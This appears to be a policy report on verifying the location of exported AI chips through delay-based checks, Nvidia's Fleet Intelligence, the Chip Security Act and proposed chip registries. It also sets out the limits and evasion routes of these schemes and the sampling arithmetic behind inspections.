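Avellar and Grunewald rate both on-site inspections and delay-based checks as highly effective, but only inspections as invasive. CSET considers delay-based checks cheaper than inspections and easier to extend to more chips. Both want inspectors to follow up on the leads these checks produce.

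In the Supermicro case, Company-1 would have had to explain why thousands of servers were silent, possibly months before the audit.

A chip has to be running and online to reply, so the method reveals little about servers in transit or in a warehouse. For shipments, US authorities have used location trackers instead. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that they secretly placed these in selected shipments they considered likely to end up in China. A tracker can show where a box went, but not where somebody moved a server after unpacking it.

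### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

The method doesn't require a new chip design. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google Cloud servers and the chip's existing ability to prove its identity. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the necessary key. Changing the chip's architecture would take two to three years, but IAPS estimates that adding the check to existing designs could take as little as six months.

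Nvidia already offers software, called Fleet Intelligence, that monitors the location of its chips. It introduced the tool in 2025 as a free, optional way for customers to monitor their GPUs and verify the chips' integrity. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is a small part of what Nvidia has sold, since it shipped over 3 million data-center GPUs in 2023 alone.

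Published descriptions differ on how Nvidia's location verification tool works. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says it relies on signed self-reporting. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it assesses location from server data and communication delays. A signed report proves which chip sent it but not necessarily where the chip was, whereas delays measured by a landmark server that the owner doesn't control can set a physical limit on the chip's distance from that server.

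Another limitation is that Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. The prototype suggests that the H100 is technically capable of it, so Nvidia's software may be the obstacle. Epoch AI's figures imply that chips older than Blackwell, which lack this support, made up nearly all of those smuggled in 2024 and about half of those smuggled in 2025.

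The new requirement would cover a cloud company like Megaspeed, but it might not cover a shell company that claims to buy servers for its own use. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which chip models it will cover or what happens to companies that refuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region also have to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners.

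### What it would cost

Landmark servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on IAPS's assumption that the network would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 each per year. The firmware would add less than $1 million. If the network checked a million chips, the landmark servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, while a single chip in a server costs more than $30,000.

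IAPS's report on location verification gives a much lower figure of under $1 million to set up the whole system and maintain it for several years. Even 100 servers at $25,000 a year each would cost more than that within five months. The lower figure could still be realistic if the operator rented time on existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration.

Investigating suspicious replies could easily cost more than collecting them. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost of a bill that would require such checks or an alternative. The office expects BIS to need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 each per year, for a total of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licenses, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate does not mention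 additional inspectors abroad, where BIS already has very few.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a revised text for the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

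Under that text, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips sent to or within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether somebody had diverted a chip to China or another "destination of concern". The department could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the department trusts, that it can account for all its chips
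- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server
- other methods that give "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The act could become law without a single landmark server. The department could also vary the requirements by region and company, and waive them in some circumstances, partly to protect American competitiveness. CSET recommends letting companies choose and test their own methods before BIS decides whether to prescribe one. It also recommends having a certified third party run the landmark servers, which might be wise given Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed.

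The text does not require the department to mandate a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or any mechanism for chips inside the United States. The department may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which would amount to a basic registry.

Congress has weakened the Chip Security Act since its introduction. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirements. If the June text became law in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be mandatory until late 2030. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which gives an owner time to prepare.

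Huizenga's June amendment is also weaker than the committee's March version on reporting. The March version required a final rule under which BIS would learn of any chip whose location a mechanism could not confirm. Under the amendment, the rule "may include" such reporting but does not have to. If the rule omitted it, a company could notice that its chips had stopped replying and not tell the government.

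Tim Scott endorsed the act, along with other bills, in early December 2026. According to Faisal, his was the last approval needed to attach it to the defense bill. The act was not yet law on 4 December, and the final text, expected within days, could still differ from Huizenga's amendment.

### Arguments over the act

Supporters of location checks argue that the United States needs some way to see where its chips go. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says exporters need confidence that their chips won't reach the Chinese military. CSET is more cautious, expecting location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs but arguing that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate.

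One opponent, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill and no written record of the conversation, but the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds make his account easier to believe.

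Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little unless you know who uses it. The first objection is weaker against occasional pings, which don't track a chip continuously. The second is stronger, because a fast reply from Singapore doesn't show whose work the chip is doing.

Nvidia's earlier objections came mainly from a fear that foreign customers would distrust any chip with built-in tracking. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, apparently prompted in part by the American proposals. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and argued that they shouldn't. But a delay-based check needs neither a kill switch nor access to the data on the chip.

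The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, says companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Huizenga's text allows more government involvement. The Commerce Department could verify locations itself and require companies to supply information for its records, so foreign customers would have some grounds to worry about American surveillance.

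The Chinese embassy has criticized a package of three export-control bills that includes the act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes the embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, as saying that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains serves nobody's interest. Liu also called on Washington to stop politicizing trade and technology. In these remarks, he objects to American restrictions in general and doesn't discuss whether timing a chip's reply is intrusive or inaccurate.

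Nvidia has since moved closer to the supporters' position. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg, which described the November announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia made the announcement just before its chief executive faced questions in Congress, and kept control over the design of its own system.

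The two sides also disagree about exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and more exports with more smuggling. Transformer sets out the opposing argument, that tracking itself could drive foreign buyers to Huawei. Buyers' reactions probably depend largely on whether they get easier access to chips in return. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that it would readily adopt Nvidia's tool if this helped its customers get approval. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would be asked to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but wouldn't have to adopt any.

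## What location verification can miss

A fast, signed reply is good evidence that a chip is near a landmark server, but only if several assumptions hold.

| Assumption | If it fails | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| The secret key stays in the chip | Another device can answer in the chip's place | Tamper-resistant packaging, or a physical fingerprint |
| Landmark servers and their records are honest | Inspectors get a false time, or compare a true one with the wrong address | Many landmarks, run by a body with no stake in the result |
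| Inspectors understand the network's delays | They accept replies from too far away, or reject honest ones | Limits based on the speed of light, with landmarks close by |
| The chip is on and connected | Inspectors get no reply | A deadline for the first reply, return requests and visits |
| Silence has consequences | The owner can unplug the chip and lose nothing | An end to sales, or chips that need regular permission to run |

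An owner who defeats the key, the landmarks or the timing can forge a location, and inspectors will believe that the chip is where it should be. Unplugging the chip takes far less skill, but inspectors will know that they have no location for it. Forging is therefore mainly worth the trouble for an owner who has to appear compliant.

### If the key leaves the chip

A signed reply proves only that the sender has the chip's key. If an owner copied the key, a device in a permitted country could reply in place of a chip that had already left. The device would be nearby, so its replies would arrive on time, and adding landmark servers would not help. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protection of the key the main security issue for remote location checks.

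James Petrie told AI Frontiers that extracting a chip's key would take highly specialized tools because, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the silicon itself. But *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its chips' security features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which an owner has for years. The H100 also appears to stop owners from reverting to older firmware, but Scher and Thiergart think this protection is probably too weak and that new chips could be necessary.

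Each chip has its own key, so an attacker would have to extract the keys one chip at a time unless a design flaw exposed many at once. One defence is a package that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expects better physical protection of the key to make location checks much more trustworthy than they are with existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop and test one version in under two years, then retrofit it to existing chips. The retrofit would miss smuggled chips, because their holders would not bring them in.

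### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by the small differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, which an owner can't copy out of the chip. Their program makes a chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter and records their order, which varies from chip to chip. The result also depends on a starting number, or seed. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its results for many seeds. A landmark server would later send the chip one of those seeds and compare the answer with the record. It would use each seed only once, so an owner could not replay an old answer.

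Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, running each chip ten times on each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of each ten runs as the record and the other two as the test. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

Identifying one chip among 24 is much easier than identifying one among a million. Even if accuracy stayed at 98.5%, the low end of the interval, a check of 100,000 honest chips would misidentify 1,500. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that a fingerprint survives aging, transport, restarts and temperature changes, or that nobody can simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses.

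Timing may be the hardest problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark server has to subtract that from the reply time to calculate the distance. A 1 percent error is 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km of fiber, more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong. The run time would therefore have to be extremely consistent, and an owner must not be able to speed up the program even slightly. Tee and Happel acknowledge both requirements but do not report how much the run time varied.

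To record the fingerprints, the manufacturer would also have to run every chip for about 12 hours before selling it. That assumes one check a day for five years, which would use 1,825 seeds, and eight runs for each seed.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measure how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory. One chip's pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. This is better evidence of stability than Tee and Happel have, though six hours is short compared with a chip's life. The method distinguished two chips with 100 percent accuracy, but they were different products with different numbers of processing units. For the harder case of two chips of the same model, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

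Some of that earlier work comes from online advertising and tracking rather than arms control. According to Bitdefender's *Researchers Discover How to Use GPU-Based Fingerprinting for User Tracking*, a study of 2,550 devices found that GPU fingerprints could extend the average time a website can track a user from 17.5 to 28 days. Browser changes may explain why tracking ended so soon, but inspectors would need a fingerprint that lasts for years.

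### Dishonest landmarks and wrong records

Landmark servers are ordinary computers, so someone could break into them and change the times they report. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a calculated location by about 700 km. A landmark inside a suspect country gives more precise results, but that country's agents can reach it more easily.

Using many measurement points makes isolated errors easy to spot. Alpay and Alpay timed a rented B200 from 169 public measurement points around the world. One point gave a physically impossible time, apparently because its operator had registered the wrong location. The other 168 gave consistent results and placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data center. An older V100, which had no measurement point as close, was placed within 270 km. This method works much less well if one attacker controls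 a large share of the measurement points.

Verification may also report a chip's location correctly while the record of where the chip belongs is wrong. If a reseller never reports a sale, an inspector may accept a reply from the old address or chase a chip that an honest buyer has moved. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers set up the landmark network, which is practical but gives a company like Nvidia a role in checking its own customers.

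Parties to a treaty might not trust landmark servers that a rival runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip with a secure processor could time the exchange with the servers itself and report only that it is in a permitted area. This would reveal less to the rival, but inspectors would have to rely on the chip to measure the time correctly as well as to protect its key.

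### Delays that inspectors misread

Internet delays are a poor guide to distance. In data that IAPS used, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, while the average between Seoul and Bratislava was 349, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Most published methods for locating computers assume that the owner has no private connection faster than the public internet. IAPS considers this assumption unrealistic for a well-funded adversary.

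A limit based on the speed of light avoids both problems, but many chips that are where they should be then reply too slowly for inspectors to confirm their location. IAPS's informal experiments suggested this was likely to happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases. Inspectors can place landmarks closer to the chips or accept slower replies, but with every extra millisecond they allow, a chip could be another 100 km away by fiber.

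In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) proposed reducing that allowance by building a 5G radio into the chip's package. The chip would reply through a licensed carrier's nearby base station, bypassing the owner's computers. In simulation, the slowest replies they would accept from an honest chip took 2.6 milliseconds longer than the fastest, compared with 39 milliseconds on an ordinary 5G network. The system rejected every reply that had traveled over an extra 300 km of fiber. With ordinary 5G, the extra fiber had to reach 2,000 km before every reply was rejected.

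These results come from a simulated cell with one chip and no other traffic, while a real data center may have thousands of chips. The design also needs new hardware and a tamper-resistant package. Inspectors would have to measure honest reply times at each site before setting a cutoff, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how to do that without the owner interfering.

### Chips that stop replying

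No location verification design can make an unplugged chip respond. Chips also stop responding for many innocent reasons, such as repairs, power cuts and network faults, so a missing response is a reason to question the owner but doesn't prove smuggling. An owner who wants to buy more chips has to answer convincingly, but a shell company set up for one order can ignore the questions.

A Malaysian broker bought 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company, and the chips stayed in Malaysia for only a few weeks. Daily location checks would have shown that the chips had stopped responding, perhaps within a day or two of being unplugged, but by then they would have been on their way to China. The seller could have refused the broker's next order, but the broker could have placed it through a new company. Location checks work better against a long series of purchases in one name, because the seller can stop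 later deliveries after an early alarm.

Failing to answer a location check would matter more if it disabled the chip. Rajaraman and colleagues propose "execution leases", short-lived permissions to compute that a chip receives each time it passes a location check. If the lease runs out, the chip stops working until it passes another check. A smuggler would then have to forge the chip's location for as long as anyone used it.

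A strict time limit also makes honest chips fail occasionally, about once in 1,000 checks in this design. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied a rule that permanently locks a chip after one failure, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. With leases, no honest chip stopped for more than one check. A second rule flagged any chip with nine or more failures in 1,000 checks. It flagged no honest chips, and it flagged all 20 chips whose replies came over 100 km of extra fiber, typically after about 370 checks.

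Current American proposals don't go this far. In 2025 Representative Foster planned a bill that would have kept unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an early draft of the Chip Security Act put off even milder measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. A serious objection to leases is that whoever issues them could shut down another country's data centers. A government might accept that from a treaty body in which it has a say, but probably not from a rival.

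Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is even weaker against an uncooperative owner because, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, it relies on software that the operator installs and can remove.

### Before the first reply

Location checks can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, because only a running chip can respond to them. A buyer can extend the period without checks to months by saying that its data center isn't ready.

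A deadline for a chip's first reply to a location check would limit the gap in monitoring, but a smuggler could still move the chip before the deadline. The trackers that American authorities hide in some shipments could help, but if every shipment carried one, smugglers would know to look for it.

Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which work even for chips still in their boxes. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Officials could lend the owner a replacement. They would need training to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers.

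### A smuggler and a state

IAPS sorts adversaries by how much they will spend on cheating and how much they fear discovery. Commercial smugglers usually have no laboratory that could extract a key and no control over a national network. They could afford to hire help, since the Chinese premium on a B300 server in April 2026 was about $56,000 per chip. But for smugglers who don't need the seller's goodwill, it is cheaper to let the chips stop responding to location checks.

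A state can spread the cost of learning to attack one chip model over thousands of chips. It can keep the chips for as long as its laboratories need, it controls the networks around them, and it can put pressure on the people who run landmark servers on its territory. IAPS thinks that only "provably secure" hardware or software could stop an adversary that has such resources and does not mind being caught, and it includes treaty verification among the hard cases.

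A state that has signed a treaty usually wants to avoid being caught, so it has more reason than a smuggler to forge a chip's replies to location checks. In many cases it wouldn't need to forge them, because reply times can't reveal that a chip has moved to a secret site nearby. Inspectors also can't ping a chip they don't know exists, such as one the state bought abroad through a front company and left out of its declaration.

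Scher and Thiergart assume the adversary is a well-resourced state and argue that access can often make up for weak technology. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to check that none leave, without waiting for better chips. That would catch even short moves, but the government would have to let foreign inspectors in.

### What researchers have yet to measure

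The biggest unknown is how much it would cost to extract a key from a modern AI chip, and how far that cost would fall by the thousandth chip. None of these studies measures either. If the cost per chip stayed above the black-market premium, a smuggler would have little reason to extract keys, though a state might still pay to do it.

It is also unclear how often chips that have not been smuggled fail to reply. If 1 percent of a million chips failed to reply on a given day, inspectors would have 10,000 cases to explain. Nvidia could estimate the rate from the GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already covers. Fingerprints need larger tests on chips of the same model, over months or years, with attackers trying to imitate the fingerprints or speed them up.

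CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that his team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks. The simulations support using the checks as a first screen, but the checks still need to be tested against people who are trying to cheat. Feldgoise also expects the added cost to deter some smugglers, but considers the number "unknowable".

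## How a universal chip registry would work

A chip registry would record every covered chip's identity, owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors need to know which chips should be where for location checks and inspections to be of much use. Nobody has built such a registry, but several proposals describe how it could work. Registering the chips already in use would be the hardest part.

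### From the factory to the shredder

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers register each chip as they make it. A new international body would run a central database of each chip's owners, declared use and transfers. A printed serial number is not secure enough to identify a chip, since the smugglers in the Supermicro case allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests adding a physical identifier during production, but leaves open how to do that cheaply without damaging the chip.

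After the first sale, every change of owner or location needs a new entry. Under the reporting rule that Grunewald and Fist drafted for BIS, each report would name both the chip's new owner and whoever owns or runs the building, because the two are often different companies. A move between two buildings of the same company would count as a change of location, and a gift to an affiliated company would count as a change of owner. A company could lease its servers to another user without reporting it, as long as the chips did not move.

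*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also proposes allowing chips suited to data centers only in factories, data centers, storage sites and elimination sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. An inspector who found a rack of these chips anywhere else could establish a violation without having to prove who diverted them. Without the time limit, an owner could claim for months that a missing shipment was still in transit.

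*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give every seller a reason to make sure the buyer registers the chip. This would work well against a company with a business to lose, but not against a shell company.

The registry would keep a failed chip on its owner's account until officials certified its destruction, as in the scrapping rules described earlier.

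### The balance that has to close

For any country, company or building, the entries over a period have to satisfy a simple equation:

opening stock + production + arrivals − departures − destruction = closing stock

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 registered chips. It makes none, imports 200,000, exports 30,000 and destroys 20,000, so it should end the year with 1,150,000. If inspectors can find only 1,138,000, the government has to explain what happened to 12,000 chips.

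The count has to balance for each chip model separately. If inspectors checked only the total number of chips, an owner could move a B200 to a secret site and replace it with an old A100, which has about one-eighth the computing capacity.

Each departure also has to match an arrival in someone else's account. Customs records already allow a crude version of this check, as in Juniewicz's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade data, but they can't identify the servers behind a discrepancy. A registry would give inspectors the serial number of every chip that one side had sent and the other had not received.

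An owner can still make the books balance by declaring chips that are no longer there, so the equation is only useful if inspectors check the closing stock themselves.

### How many chips to check

The formula for finding replica servers also works for a registry. If a share *m* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives an example for a country with 2 million listed chips.

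| Share missing | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap | Missing chips out of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | 100,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 200 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total number of chips, so 300 checks work about as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000. Inspectors can also spread the checks over time. If 1 percent of the chips stay missing, 60 checks a quarter have a 45 percent chance of revealing a missing chip in the first quarter and a 91 percent chance within a year.

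*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying limits on AI training, points out that inspectors will need larger samples as chips become more powerful and training methods more efficient. A program that wants the computing power of 10,000 H100s can get it by diverting about 4,000 B200s. In a country with 2 million listed chips, using B200s instead of H100s lowers the missing share from 0.5 to 0.2 percent and raises the required sample from about 600 to 1,500 chips.

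The formula also assumes that honest reporting produces no errors. In practice, technicians will swap a chip and forget to report it. If honest mistakes affect 0.5 percent of the entries, a sample of 300 will usually turn up one or two, and inspectors can't treat each one as smuggling. They would need a sample of more than 1,000 to reliably tell an error rate of 1.5 percent from one of 0.5 percent.

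Inspectors also have to draw the sample from the whole list. If they save on travel by checking 300 chips in one building, they learn almost nothing about the other buildings.

### Random return requests

A registry would also allow the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose. BIS would draw serial numbers from the registry, and owners would have at most two days to send in those chips. They would have to use an established courier such as DHL, which would make it harder to send a chip from somewhere else. A late or missing chip, or signs of tampering, would trigger an investigation or an on-site audit.

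The receiving offices would need secure storage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where diversion is most likely, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The registry should ideally also cover resales between foreign countries, but they doubt every government would cooperate.

They expect little disruption, because data centers replace failed chips anyway. At the replacement rate on the University of Illinois system described earlier, an owner of 2,000 chips replaces about nine a year. That argument holds if BIS draws its sample from a whole country, since 300 requests among a million chips would add little to the roughly 4,500 replacements owners already make a year. But it doesn't hold for checks on a single company, because BIS would have to recall nearly 280 chips from an owner of 2,000 to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1 percent were missing.

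Return requests would also be less useful under a treaty, because a government that had moved declared chips to a secret site in its own country could fetch the requested chip and deliver it on time. The covert program would lose the use of one chip for a few days. To catch this, inspectors would have to arrive unannounced at the declared site and ask to see the chip there.

### Counting the chips already in use

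A registry can track new chips from the factory, but it must first count the millions already in service. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled into China, about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, which implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. A 1 percent error in the first count would be about 220,000 H100e, a third of the estimated smuggled total. If a government left that many out of its opening stock, its accounts would still balance every year, so they would not reveal the error.

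The error in public estimates is much larger than 1 percent. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of other owners (*Changelog*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the computing capacity of Google's own TPU chips at almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

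Inspectors with legal powers could count chips far more accurately than Epoch AI, which has to work backward from revenue and prices because, as its *Methodology* explains, Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip. Google, for example, knows how many TPUs it has, and inspectors could require it to declare the number. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so accurate declarations from them would cover most of the total. Everyone else holds about 6.4 million H100e, and an error of 220,000 would probably be in that portion.

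Sales records are the best starting point for finding undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of them from chip designers and from server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even a classified government program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. If the records include serial numbers, inspectors can compare them with the owners' declarations and list the manufactured chips that nobody has declared. They would then know how many chips to look for and who first bought them, even if that buyer was a front company, but they would still have to find out where the chips are.

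Power data can reveal large sites. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100e need over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. At that rate, 220,000 H100e would draw roughly 150 megawatts. A single site that size needs large transmission lines, which are visible in satellite images. A hundred and fifty sites of 1 megawatt each would be much harder to find. Electricity meters also can't count chips precisely, since a 1 percent error at a 100-megawatt data center hides about 1,500 H100e. Chips in storage draw no power, so meters miss them entirely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running.

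Inspectors would then have to visit the clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the largest, which have the most computing power and are the easiest to find.

| Clusters larger than | Under monitoring by | Most useful evidence for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | Sales records, visits, satellite images, power data |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | Sales records, visits |
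| 100 H100e | Day 100 | Sales records, visits |
| 16 H100e | Two years | Sales records |

They also expect whistleblowers and surveillance of the black market to help at every size. The schedule doesn't quite fit their own draft treaty, which gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100e. Two years is more believable, but it also gives a government time to hide small lots. A government that expected the treaty could split a cluster of 10,000 chips into lots of fewer than 100 before it took effect. The draft forbids this once it is in force, but inspectors would first have to find the lots.

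As the world's AI computing capacity grows, chips made before the registry began will make up a smaller share of it. Epoch AI estimates that capacity tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, a registry that covered only new chips would include two-thirds of the total after one year and eight-ninths after two. The older chips would still exist, however, and a treaty that capped production would keep their share high. Delaying the registry would also increase the number of existing chips to count at the start. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

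### Production that nobody records

A registry can't reveal the diversion of chips that were never registered. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor production from silicon and high-bandwidth memory fabrication through packaging and testing, and halt it at any plant where monitoring isn't possible. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. It let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years and weigh, and in some cases X-ray, the vehicles leaving them.

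Two or three companies make nearly all the fast memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines, so a secret factory for leading chips is unlikely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also says that a plant making untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the leading edge would be very hard to build.

Hidden production at a known factory is a more realistic danger. A registry that relied on Nvidia's sales records would have missed all the silicon that TSMC made for Huawei. One that started at the factory would have recorded it, but perhaps under the wrong customer.

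A plant could also overstate its failure rate. Suppose it packages a million chips and 25 percent fail. If it reported 30 percent, it could divert 50,000 working chips before they entered the registry. Inspectors would have to count the rejects as carefully as the finished chips.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but would probably not be a party to a treaty that China signed. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through an agreement that also includes the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

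### Four designs compared

None of the main proposals is quite a universal registry. The rule Grunewald and Fist propose is the easiest to introduce, because BIS could adopt it without new legal powers or a larger budget. They modeled it on an existing reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras. But sellers would have until the end of the following month to report a transfer, and a smuggler could send the chips on to China before then.

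Hendrycks and colleagues would require a license for each sale, naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the license if they reported every resale and relocation. The proposal is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and it relies on national officials for enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect satellites to detect undeclared data centers easily, which seems too optimistic for a covert program. Scher and colleagues consider satellite images only somewhat useful for detecting clusters of 1,000 H100e. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than buildings for this reason, and because new training methods let many small data centers work together.

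The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a full registry, though it leaves out small lots of chips. Governments would update their lists every 90 days, and inspectors could watch each transfer.

Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), large owners would have to declare their clusters, and inspectors would trace random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. A registry of individual chips would make this easier, but the paper treats it as optional. The scheme has six layers of verification, including security features in the chips, devices attached to them, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. Each layer should be able to expose a violation if the others fail.

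| Design | What goes on record | When | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Transfers with a foreign party or place, above 100 chips in three months | Up to two months afterward | Domestic sales, small lots and chips that never move |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Each licensed sale, resale and move | Before the sale, or by later notice | No international check on the host government |
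| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster above 16 H100e and all new chips | 14 days before a transfer; full update every 90 days | Small lots and undeclared old stock |
| Baker and colleagues | Large clusters, with samples of chips | Not fixed | Old stock, and technology that still needs development |

Baker and colleagues also argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. If the registry made it risky to divert listed chips, a covert program would turn to old stock, small lots or unrecorded production. That is a good reason to spend more on the first count than on sampling more of the declared chips.

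### Secrecy, cost and trust

A complete registry would also give an attacker a list of targets. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership of chips less sensitive than what the chips are doing, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The concern is still reasonable, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage their data centers, and Scher and colleagues see an advantage in keeping chips in a few known places, where they are easier to strike in a crisis.

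Encryption could reduce this risk. A government could submit a sealed entry for each chip and open only the ones that inspectors drew at random. It couldn't change an entry afterward, and the other side would never see the whole list. Inspectors would still learn the locations of the chips they checked, which would be a problem at military data centers. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, but admit that other parties might think this unfair. For private owners, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting the registry to chips or quantities that individuals rarely own.

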